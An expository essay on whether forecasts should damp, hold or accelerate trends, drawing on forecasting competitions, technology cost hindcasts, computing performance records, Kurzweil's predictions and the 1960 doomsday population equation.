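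On the 1,001 series, damping the trend in Holt's method reduced the average error over all lead times from 18.1% to 16.2%. The Holt forecasts in this comparison used the better starting values, so the starting values do not explain the gain. Damping reduced the average error from 8.7% to 8.3% at one step ahead and from 24.8% to 21.7% at 18 steps. The median error over all lead times fell less, from 8.8% to 8.4%.

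The gain came from series with erratic trends. In a sample of 111 series, the fitting procedure damped the trend in over 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20% of the yearly ones. On the yearly series, it was no more accurate than Holt's method. A commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski damped every trend, and its forecasts fell well below the data at long lead times when the trend was strong.

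Gardner and McKenzie considered only values of φ from 0 to 1. Most of the yearly series ended up at 1, and a higher value, which would mean acceleration, might have fit some of those better. Their results are therefore good evidence against extending an erratic trend in full, but they do not test acceleration directly.

### M3, M4 and M5

Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the series from the 1982 competition, where linear trends were already known to overshoot. Two later competitions allowed a fairer test on new data. Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the results of M3 in 2000, and Makridakis and colleagues ran M4 in 2018. Both competitions measured the error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome.

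| Competition | Series | No trend | Linear trend (Holt) | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 3,003 | 14.3% | 14.6% | 13.6% |
| M4 | 100,000 | 13.1% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

Damping reduced the linear trend's error by about 10% on the original series, 7% in M3 and 8% in M4, a modest but fairly consistent gain. The ranking of the linear trend against no trend is less certain. On a second M4 measure, which scales each error by the typical size of past changes in the series, the linear trend beat no trend (1.77 against 1.89), though the damped trend was still best at 1.72.

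Neither competition included quadratic smoothing among its standard benchmarks, so the 1982 result remains the main direct test. Two later methods show that a curved trend can help under the right conditions. Slawek Smyl won M4 by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network that supplied the trend. The network could learn typical shapes from thousands of series, whereas Brown's quadratic had to estimate its curve from a single series. The local and global trend models of Smyl and colleagues fit each series separately and allow growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. They outperformed the best original entries on the M3 data, though such growth slows down on a logarithmic scale.

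The M5 competition, held in 2020, changed what was known about forecasting methods in general but provides little evidence about trends. Entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart for the next 28 days, and the winner used machine learning across many products at once. Over four weeks, a product's long-run trend matters much less than the day of the week, promotions and days with no sales.

### The argument for conservatism

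J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe turned findings like these into a general principle in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2015). Their rule is to be conservative, meaning consistent with cumulative knowledge about the past and present. They recommend shrinking a trend when the series is unstable, when the trend conflicts with known causes, when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data, or when the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions.

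As when using only part of an estimated curvature, the forecaster leaves out some of the real trend to reduce the effect of noise.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe found 105 papers with experimental comparisons relevant to their 28 guidelines, and 102 of them supported the guidelines. Ignoring a guideline increased the error by more than two-fifths on average. But most of the guidelines concern matters other than damping, such as combining forecasts or structuring expert judgement. The evidence on damping is much narrower, with Armstrong's 2006 review counting ten comparisons, in which damping reduced errors by about 5% on average. Some of the research also shares data and authors. Armstrong and Lusk proposed shrinking trends at long lead times as a hypothesis in 1983, after seeing the first competition's results.

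Being conservative in this sense can mean forecasting continued change. If a technology's cost has fallen at a similar rate for decades and the causes are still at work, cumulative knowledge supports forecasting that the rate will continue.

### How far the results apply to technology

Many technology series have strong, persistent trends, so they resemble the yearly competition series, on which damping brought no gain. This weakens the case for damping them but does less to strengthen the case for forecasting acceleration, because the precision of an estimated curvature depends heavily on the length of the record. Many AI series have far fewer than 48 values, the length of the shortest monthly series in M3.

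The scale of the data matters more, because most of the smoothing methods worked in raw units, where steady exponential growth looks like acceleration. That could have given the quadratic an advantage, but most business series grow too slowly for it to matter. At 0.5% a month, a series grows by 9.4% in 18 months, and a straight line from the same starting slope gives 9.0%. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows almost sixfold in that time. From the same starting slope, a straight line in raw units gives a factor of 2.8, a quadratic that matches the initial curvature gives 4.4, and a damped trend with φ = 0.9 gives only 1.8. The competition results are therefore no reason to prefer a straight line in raw units for a fast-growing technology. They are more relevant to acceleration on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is already a straight line.

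The error measure used in 1982 also favoured low forecasts. A forecast four times too high had an error of 300%, while one four times too low had an error of 75%. This made the quadratic's overshooting look worse than it would have under logarithmic errors, which suit technology. The percentage measure in M3 and M4 counts both mistakes as 120%, so the case for damping does not depend on this bias.

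Few competition series grew by orders of magnitude, so the competitions contain few examples of a technology that helps to improve itself. If such feedback is strong, the competitions will understate the value of allowing for acceleration. But rapid growth can also reach physical or economic limits within the forecast period, limits that slowly growing sales may never approach. Hindcasts on technology data are better evidence of which effect is larger.

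The 1982 competition also applied the quadratic to every series automatically, whereas people usually forecast acceleration for a particular technology and for a reason. Paul Newbold, another of the reviewers, objected that sensible forecasters look at a graph and think about the subject before they choose a method. Knowledge of the subject could help them identify the few series where acceleration is real. But a forecaster who starts to expect acceleration after one striking result may be picking out a series because of chance variation, which the automatic procedure did not do. Some evidence on the value of expert choice comes from the Box-Jenkins method, which required an analyst to examine each series and choose a model. This took over an hour per series on average, and Gardner saw no important advantage for the method anywhere in the results.

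## Do technology cost forecasts improve when the rate of decline can change?

Technology costs are a better test than business series because many have fallen quickly and fairly steadily for decades. Forecasters usually apply one of two rules. A Moore-type forecast, which generalises Gordon Moore's observation about chips, assumes that cost falls by a fixed fraction each year, so its trend is steady on a logarithmic scale. A Wright-type forecast assumes that cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Theodore Wright described this pattern in aeroplane manufacturing in 1936. Under his rule, the decline can speed up or slow down over time, depending on how fast production grows.

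### How faster production speeds up a Wright-type forecast

Let C be the cost, t the time in years and Z the cumulative production, with C₀ and Z₀ their starting values. The two rules are

Moore: ln C = ln C₀ − kt

Wright: ln C = ln C₀ − b·ln(Z/Z₀).

Under Wright's rule, each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If Z grows at a constant exponential rate r, then ln(Z/Z₀) = rt, and Wright's rule becomes Moore's with k = br.

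In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated b at 0.38 for solar panels, which means that cost fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which grew by about 37% a year (r = 0.318). That made k 0.121, so cost fell by about 11.4% a year.

Suppose that yearly production has also been growing by 37% a year and suddenly starts to grow by 61%. Cumulative production responds gradually because it still includes panels from earlier years. The yearly fall in cost is 11.4% at first, 14.1% after two years and 15.9% after five, and it approaches 16.6%. The fall in cost therefore accelerates on a logarithmic scale even though b has not changed. If yearly production instead stayed level, the fall in cost would slow from 11.4% a year to under 3% after ten years.

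The acceleration therefore comes from a second forecast, of production, which may be harder to get right. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2020 it supplied only about 3% of electricity and under 1% of the energy that final users consumed, according to figures in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). To reach 20% by 2027, it would have had to grow by nearly 60% a year, compared with an average of 44% over the previous three decades. Many forecasters expect production to follow an S-curve instead, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating such curves.

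### Hindcasts of the two rules

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Two were Moore's and Wright's rules, and a third was Wright's rule with a one-year lag. In a fourth, from Goddard, cost depends on current yearly production, as it would if economies of scale drove progress. The fifth, from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, combined yearly and cumulative production, and the sixth, from William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production. The researchers hindcast with each formula, fitting it to all the data from before each forecast date.

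Wright's rule did best, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's was worse at short lead times. The Nordhaus formula fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula did poorly at long lead times, which they attributed to its extra parameter. The differences in accuracy among the five remaining formulas were only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies.

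Lafond and colleagues compared Moore's and Wright's rules again on 51 technologies. They used the same hindcasting design as Farmer and Lafond, but gave the Wright-type forecasts the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, forecasts from the two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's rule was slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts to check.

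The results are so close because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out swings in yearly production. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this effect. If production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as that of yearly production. For most technologies in the data, cumulative production grew so smoothly that it worked much like a measure of time.

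An earlier comparison favoured Wright's rule more strongly. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth 2023; journal version 2008) used older data to forecast later costs for a range of technologies. Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth found Wright's rule vastly superior to a time trend. But Alberth forecast over a given number of doublings of production, not a given number of years, so the tests are not directly comparable.

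None of this establishes that a Wright-type forecast is correct to predict faster cost declines when production speeds up. To test that, researchers would need many technologies whose production growth changed sharply, and Nagy and colleagues had too few. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because cheaper products attract more buyers, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, which counts against Wright's rule.

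Faster production growth would also make the forecast less precise, even if Wright's rule were correct, because an error in b matters more when production doubles more times. For a ten-year forecast based on five past changes, the expected squared error is about 30 times the variance of the yearly shocks if cumulative production keeps growing at the same rate. If it grows 50% faster, the expected squared error is 55 times that variance, which makes the typical error about a third larger.

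### Should a forecaster use only recent data?

A forecaster can also let the rate change by estimating it from the last few years alone. The cost of doing so follows from Farmer and Lafond's error formula, in which the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead from m past changes is proportional to

τ + τ²/m,

apart from the correction for having to estimate the size of the shocks. For a ten-year forecast, this is 30 with five past changes and 16.25 with 16. If the true rate is constant, throwing away the 11 older changes increases the typical error by 36%.

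Using only recent data gives better forecasts only if the rate has changed by more than one standard error, as with Boot and Pick's trend breaks. If the rate changed exactly five years ago and the shocks are independent, that threshold is 0.54 times the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. For solar panel prices, that standard deviation is about 0.15 in logarithms, so the rate of decline would have to jump from 10% a year to about 17% before ignoring the older data improved the forecast. The forecaster would also have to know when the jump happened.

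Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts on their cost records using windows of 4 to 16 past changes. Errors fell as the window grew, at roughly the pace the formula predicts for a constant rate. If large, lasting changes in rate were common, adding older data should eventually have made the forecasts worse. The pattern was the same with windows of up to 35 changes, though only five technologies had records that long.

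The errors were still larger than independent shocks would explain. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that shocks in neighbouring years were correlated, with a best-fitting estimate of about 0.45. A year of unusually fast progress therefore tends to be followed by another, even when the long-run rate is constant, so two years of rapid price cuts are weaker evidence of acceleration than they would be if shocks were independent. Including this correlation in the forecasts reduced the errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

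Alberth tried a gentler method, keeping all the data but giving exponentially more weight to recent years, because the relationship between production and cost can change. Wind turbines, for example, may have become more expensive to make as they grew larger, and their cost could fall faster once their size settled. The weighted forecasts were typically less biased than those from ordinary least squares, but weighting also makes the estimate noisier, so less bias does not guarantee smaller errors. The forecasts held the latest estimated rate per doubling constant, so they tested whether updating the rate helps, not whether further changes in it can be predicted.

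None of these studies tested a quadratic or any other forecast in which the rate keeps changing with time, and no large hindcast of technology costs seems to have done so. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since both formulas with an extra parameter did worse than simpler ones in the tests by Nagy and colleagues. The records are also short, often 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives the shocks a standard deviation of about 0.096 for a cost that falls by 10% a year. With 15 yearly changes, the rate of decline would have to rise by about 8 percentage points over the record, say from 6% to 14%, just for the acceleration to equal its standard error. Few of the technologies in these datasets are likely to have sped up that much.

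Some evidence also suggests that cost declines tend to slow. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, costs more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly higher than the steady forecast, even though they selected improving technologies, which should have left out some that stalled. If acceleration were typical, costs would have been lower than the forecast. Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, asked whether the cost reduction per doubling stays constant. Hogan, Elshaw and colleagues (2020), in *Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory for Non-Constant Production Rates*, point to evidence that it shrinks in some cases as producers make more units.

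These datasets are narrow, however. Much of the data is on chemicals, mostly from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, and researchers tend to collect records of products that succeeded. The results are strong evidence for steady trends in ordinary industrial products but weaker evidence for technologies with unusual growth, such as solar power.

### Solar power

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. From 1980 onwards the price fell by an average of about 10% a year, which implies it had fallen by about 17% a year between 1956 and 1980. The 17% rate depends on a single price from a time when solar cells had hardly any customers. But anyone who extended that rate from 1980 would have predicted about 5 cents a watt for 2013, so extending a steady trend can also produce a forecast that is far too optimistic.

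In the mid-2000s the price stopped falling and began to rise as key materials ran short. A forecaster who used only those years would have predicted little or no further decline. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a Moore-type trend to data from 1977 to 2009 and treated the rise as temporary. They forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents.

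The best-known official projections for that period were much more pessimistic. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams made these projections using large models of energy and the economy that inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the actual decline was 15% a year. The International Energy Agency's cost projections were also consistently too high.

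The table compares simple forecasts from 2010, with the cost in that year set to 100.

| Forecast | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020 | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100 | 5.1 |
| Average official projection | 2.6% | 77 | 3.9 |
| Upper limit of official projections | 6% | 54 | 2.7 |
| Lower steady trend | 7% | 48 | 2.5 |
| Long-run steady trend | 10% | 35 | 1.8 |
| Actual outcome | 15% | 20 | – |

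The 10% row benefits slightly from hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond calculated that average from panel prices up to 2013. If prices fell faster from 2010 to 2013 than before, a forecaster in 2010 would have measured a lower rate. The 7% row allows for this, and it is still more accurate than every official projection.

Many of the official models used Wright's rule, but their builders added limits on how fast solar power could spread and how low its cost could fall. Actual costs have since repeatedly fallen below those cost floors. The models' projections of installed solar capacity were also too low. Using the parameters of Lafond and colleagues, a forecaster who assumed flat yearly production would have predicted that costs would fall by an average of about 5% a year over a decade. The average official projection was for an even slower fall, so an assumption of slow production growth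 probably does not explain it alone. Though they may have looked cautious, the official projections amounted to a forecast that the decline in costs would slow sharply.

Forecasters in 2010 had little reason to predict acceleration from the price record, since the most recent change had been a slowdown. Predicting it would have been more accurate, but the outcome was still within the normal range of error for a steady trend. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar panels, including correlated shocks, imply that a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. The 10% trend missed by a factor of 1.8, though the comparison is rough because the error estimate is for panels and the outcome is for whole systems. So one decade of 15% declines does not by itself establish that the underlying rate has changed.

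The forecast for the following decade depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline. If the cost in 2020 is 100, a return to the long-run annual rate of 10% gives 35 in 2030, while keeping the latest rate of 15% gives 20. If the rate rises by another 5 percentage points, to an average of 20%, the cost is 11. The highest forecast is more than three times the lowest, yet all three are consistent with the same history. When Way and colleagues published their study in 2022, material shortages had raised solar costs again, as they had in the mid-2000s.

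Way and colleagues preferred a Wright-type forecast with explicit error ranges. They tested it on past data for solar, wind and batteries, whose costs have fallen by roughly 10% a year over several decades. Most of the later costs fell within the 95% ranges, though these tests used actual later production. Their forecasts to 2050 assume that production will slow as these technologies take over the energy system, so costs fall more slowly too. In their fastest scenario, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

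They also cite a retrospective comparison in which statistical forecasts from past data were more reliable than expert judgement. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### DNA sequencing

The most extreme record in Farmer and Lafond's data is the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, with 13 yearly values starting in 2001. The cost fell by an average of 57% a year, or about 24,000-fold over the record. The yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.83 in logarithms, compared with 0.15 for solar panels. Much of this variation came from a sudden break in the trend around 2008, when sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel.

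In 2007, a forecaster would have had at most six yearly changes to work with. Neither a steady trend nor a quadratic fitted to those changes could have predicted the effect of a switch that had not yet happened. The new machines already existed, so someone who knew the field could have assigned a higher probability to a large fall. They would have been predicting a trend break from engineering knowledge, with little evidence in the price record for its size or date.

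After the break, forecasters instead risked predicting costs that were too low. A genome cost roughly $5,000 in 2013. If the cost had continued to fall by 57% a year, it would be about 9 cents in 2026. That 57% average includes the slower years before 2008, so a forecaster who extended only the steep fall would have predicted an even lower cost, and one who expected the fall to keep getting steeper would have gone lower still.

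Farmer and Lafond's formula does at least show that the forecast is very uncertain. With 12 past changes and a forecast 13 years ahead, the typical error is a factor of about 75 in either direction, even if the shocks are independent and their size is known exactly. Two standard deviations above the 9-cent forecast is about $500. But the formula treats the break as an ordinary shock that could recur in any year, whereas the switch to parallel machines could happen only once.

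## What became of forecasts that extended long-run acceleration?

Most records of technology costs are short, but those for computing, data storage and communication go back to the nineteenth century and provide the best statistical evidence that a rate of progress can rise over several generations. Forecasters have extrapolated long-run acceleration in computing, aviation, population and the world economy, and some of the dates they predicted have now passed.

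### Six long records of information technology

The six records that Nagy and colleagues analysed in 2011 came from a database compiled by Koh and Magee. Storage, bandwidth and calculating speed each have two records, one of performance and one of performance per dollar. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century. The storage records run from punch cards to optical disks, and the computing records run from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

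Koh and Magee had assumed that each record was a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To test this, Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve that can bend either way, based on a transformation by the statisticians George Box and David Cox:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Here α sets the curve's level, β its pace and λ its shape. As λ approaches 0, the curve becomes a plain exponential. A positive λ makes growth slower than exponential, and λ = 1 gives a straight line in raw units. A negative λ gives a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity when the expression in the outer brackets falls to zero. In the earlier formula for a hyperbolic trend, Y = C/(T − t)^p, the power p equals −1/λ.

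The shape parameter also determines how fast the doubling time changes. The growth rate of y is β/(1 + λ(α + βt)), so its inverse changes linearly with time. The doubling time is 0.693 times that inverse and changes by 0.693λ years per year. For example, if λ were −0.05 and the doubling time were 2 years today, it would shrink by about 13 days a year and reach zero in 58 years.

In all six records, the estimate of λ was negative and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This gave Nagy and colleagues a second reason, besides their trend-break test, to reject a plain exponential in every case. They also calculated when each curve would reach infinity, but the dates were too uncertain to be meaningful. Two-piece and double exponential curves fitted about as well, so the records are strong evidence of past acceleration but do not show whether it will continue.

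Nagy and colleagues suggested a mechanism that could produce the hyperbolic curve. In it, an innovation has many separate requirements and is complete only when the slowest of them is ready. If the requirements are numerous and independent enough, the completion date will usually follow one of three standard probability distributions. One of these has a latest possible date, which becomes the date when the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. Another has no latest date and produces a plain exponential, so the mechanism allows for acceleration but gives no reason to expect it.

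They also warned that their curves "may not be predictive of future performance", and they did not test the hyperbolic or double exponential curves in their later hindcasts on cost data.

### One jump, two jumps or a smooth curve

The economist William Nordhaus had already studied a longer record of computing costs in *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* (2007). He compared machines from 1850 to 2006 with calculation by hand and found that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Before the Second World War, productivity in computing rose by only about 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. A Chow test put the most likely trend break at 1944, although the data could not clearly distinguish that year from those around it.

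Reliable figures for both price and performance exist for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as a factor of three. But errors of this size could not have created the break, because costs fell more than a thousandfold within two decades of it.

Nordhaus also estimated the rate for each decade after 1945. The table shows those rates as the time the cost of computing took to halve.

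| Period | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

On a double exponential or hyperbolic curve, each halving time is shorter than the one before. That happened only once in Nordhaus's data, around 1985, in a second acceleration that was also highly significant. The smaller changes were not statistically significant, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before 1985. The record therefore looks more like two jumps than a smooth curve, though the second looks larger because it followed an unusually slow decade.

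Others saw continuing acceleration in the same history. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray divided that history into three overlapping periods. Performance per dollar doubled every 7 years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 from 1900 onwards and fitted a double exponential. Under his "law of accelerating returns", progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. The curve had continued through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so he expected some new technology to take over whenever the current one reached its limits.

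The mathematics in Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) makes the argument easier to assess. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing speed is proportional to W. If computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their speed, then

dW/dt = aW,

and W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then assumed that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, at rate c:

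dW/dt = a·e^(ct)·W, so ln W = constant + (a/c)·e^(ct).

This is a double exponential. In this model, using better computers to build better computers produces only a steady trend, and the acceleration comes from growing resources. The acceleration would fade if spending stopped growing exponentially, or if each advance took more research than the one before.

### Computing after the curves were drawn

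In an early check on newer data, Rieber's 2014 *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* extended Koh and Magee's data on calculations per dollar and found that growth was still exponential but had not accelerated further. Some other measures had slowed. Manufacturers had quadrupled the capacity of DRAM memory chips every three years for two decades, but only doubled it between 2006 and 2010. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and fell well short of the industry roadmap projection that Kurzweil used in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

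Clock speeds stalled mainly because of heat. Until about 2004, manufacturers could fit more transistors into the same chip area without increasing power use, a relationship called Dennard scaling. When this relationship broke down, they put several processor cores on each chip instead, which helps most with work that can be split into parallel tasks.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using four standard benchmarks for ordinary processors (CPUs) and separate data for graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Averaged over the benchmarks, the cost of computing on CPUs fell by 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% from 2005 to 2015 and 3% from 2015 to 2022. On GPUs, it fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% after that. The 3% figure for CPUs is low partly because costs rose on one benchmark.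 For integer calculations run in parallel, costs still fell by 11% a year over the same period.

Nordhaus's record ends in 2006, and a forecaster then could have extended it in several ways. The next table compares four of these extensions with the outcomes implied by Coyle and Hampton's fitted trends. The accelerating forecast assumes that the rate kept rising as fast as it had between the periods 1945–1980 and 1980–2006.

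| Forecast or outcome | Average yearly fall | Total fall, 2006–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate since 1850 | 17% | 21-fold |
| Rate of 1945–1980 | 31% | 370-fold |
| Rate since 1980 | 47% | 28,000-fold |
| Accelerating rate | 56% | 550,000-fold |
| Outcome for CPUs, average | 12% | 8-fold |
| Outcome for CPUs, parallel integer work | 18% | 22-fold |
| Outcome for GPUs | 23% | 71-fold |

The forecast that assumed acceleration was the worst, but the one that held the latest rate steady was also far too optimistic, by a factor of about 400 even for GPUs. The latest rate included the unusually fast fall in chip prices during the 1990s. The forecast based on the average rate since 1850 came closest. That must be partly luck, because the average mixes microprocessors with mechanical calculators, and nobody in 2006 had a good reason to prefer it.

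The comparison is rough because, as Coyle and Hampton caution, prices for chips and for complete computers can diverge. The table also leaves out the one-off saving from moving suitable work from CPUs to GPUs, which would have to be about 400-fold for the steady trend to have continued. The slowdown itself is more certain than its date, which the working paper puts in the mid-2010s and the journal version by Coyle and Hampton puts at 2010.

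Gains in computing's energy efficiency slowed as well. According to New Space Economy's *The long tug of war between computing power and energy* (2026), computing per unit of energy doubled about every 1.5 years for more than half a century. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, and for high-performance machines it was 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The efficiency of those machines rose about 94-fold over the 15 years. At the earlier rate, it would have risen about 1,000-fold.

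The fastest supercomputers kept improving quickly, but not at an accelerating rate. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test, the leading machine performed about 60 billion operations a second in June 1993, 2.57 quadrillion in November 2010 and 1,742 quadrillion in November 2024. The doubling time lengthened from about 1.1 years between 1993 and 2010 to about 1.5 years between 2010 and 2024. Had the earlier rate continued, the 2024 leader would have been about eight times as fast.

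Kurzweil's curve can still appear to fit well on a long graph after it has stopped giving useful forecasts, because a recent slowdown is hard to see at that scale. Costs in Nordhaus's record fell by nearly 13 powers of ten, while a 400-fold miss is less than three. Some people still see the curve as intact, including the investor Steve Jurvetson, who maintains in steve.blog's *Moore's law over 125 years* (2023) that the double exponential holds over 120 years.

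### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil also made many dated predictions in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Some directly extrapolated the hardware curve. He predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and that a $4,000 machine would perform 20 million billion in 2019. This is a 5,000-fold improvement per dollar in ten years, or a doubling about every 10 months.

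The 2009 figure was reasonable for graphics cards but too high for ordinary processors. By then, some graphics cards costing well under $1,000 could do more than a trillion calculations a second. The improvement over the next decade was far smaller than predicted. Coyle and Hampton's GPU trends imply a gain of about 15-fold between 2009 and 2019.

Most of Kurzweil's predictions concerned products and how people would use them, which makes them harder to grade. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he assessed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. Their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong. In 2020, Armstrong had 34 volunteers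 grade 105 statements about 2019, and they judged more than half to be clearly false.

The large difference between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' suggests that scores depend heavily on how generously a grader reads the wording. Independent graders are more credible, and getting about half right is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead. The worse result for 2019 partly reflects the longer lead time. Nobody published a matching set of predictions in 1999 based on steady progress, so the grades cannot be directly compared with those of a steady-progress forecast. The hardware forecast is better evidence against acceleration, because the size and direction of its error are clear.

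### Speed curves for aircraft and spacecraft

The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* recounts how, in 1953, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles over time. The Wright brothers flew at 6.8 km/h in 1903, a jet passed 1,000 km/h in 1947, and the record stood at 1,215 km/h by the end of 1953. The Air Force extended this accelerating curve, which then reached orbital speed within four years and made a trip to the Moon seem possible soon afterwards.

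The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, although even optimists had expected a landing no earlier than about 2000. This is one of the best results for an acceleration forecast. However, the account comes second-hand from the writer Damien Broderick, and people are more likely to retell a forecast that came true. The forecasters also had evidence besides a curve, since German V-2 rockets had flown at over 5,000 km/h in 1944, more than four times the aircraft record of 1953. Someone who knew about rockets could have predicted a large jump in speed without assuming that the acceleration would continue after it.

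The rocket engineer and writer G. Harry Stine extended the speed curves in "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", a 1961 article in the magazine *Analog*. He projected that crewed vehicles would approach infinite speed by 1982. Yuri Gagarin had just orbited the Earth at about 28,000 km/h, so the human speed record had doubled more than four times since 1953. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h, roughly 1.4 times Gagarin's speed, and nobody had gone faster by 1982.

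Stine made the forecast at almost the worst time, just after a new technology had produced most of its gain. The newest points on the curve were the most exciting and influenced the extrapolation most, but they gave little indication of what would come after rockets. Going much faster would have taken far more energy, and there was little reason to do it once astronauts could reach the Moon.

### Infinite population in November 2026

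In most biological populations, crowding eventually slows growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans might be different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population could then improve living conditions and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with population N in proportion to N^(1/k), which produces hyperbolic growth. Fitting the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, they got

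N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%. Each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before infinity, so the growth rate keeps rising.

The estimated date of infinity was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the paper's title gave it as Friday, 13 November 2026. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

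The next table compares the equation's results with United Nations population estimates. It also shows a trend with steady growth of 1.5% a year, based on the equation's population and growth rate for 1960. All values are mid-year populations in billions.

| Year | Equation | Steady trend | Actual | Error of equation | Error of steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 | −11% | −14% |
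| 1990 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | −4% | −17% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.2 | +14% | −17% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 | +60% | −16% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 | +263% | −13% |

The equation did well for 30 years, and in 1990 its error was only about a quarter of the steady trend's. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Soon afterwards the equation's predictions began to diverge from the actual population, and by 2010 they were much less accurate than the steady trend.

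Checking whether the growth rate was still rising would have exposed the failure by about 1980, much sooner than comparing population levels did. The equation implies growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, or 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1990. The forecast of the population level still looked good some 25 years after the acceleration had ended, partly because the actual population was already about 7% above the equation's value in 1960.

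The stated margin of 5.5 years was also too narrow, because it included only the uncertainty in fitting a hyperbola and not the uncertainty about whether a hyperbola was the right curve. *End of the world in 2026?* (rf.mokslasplius.lt) reports a reasonably nice fit with a power of 1.17 and a date of around 2100, so a small change in the curve's shape can move the date by more than 70 years.

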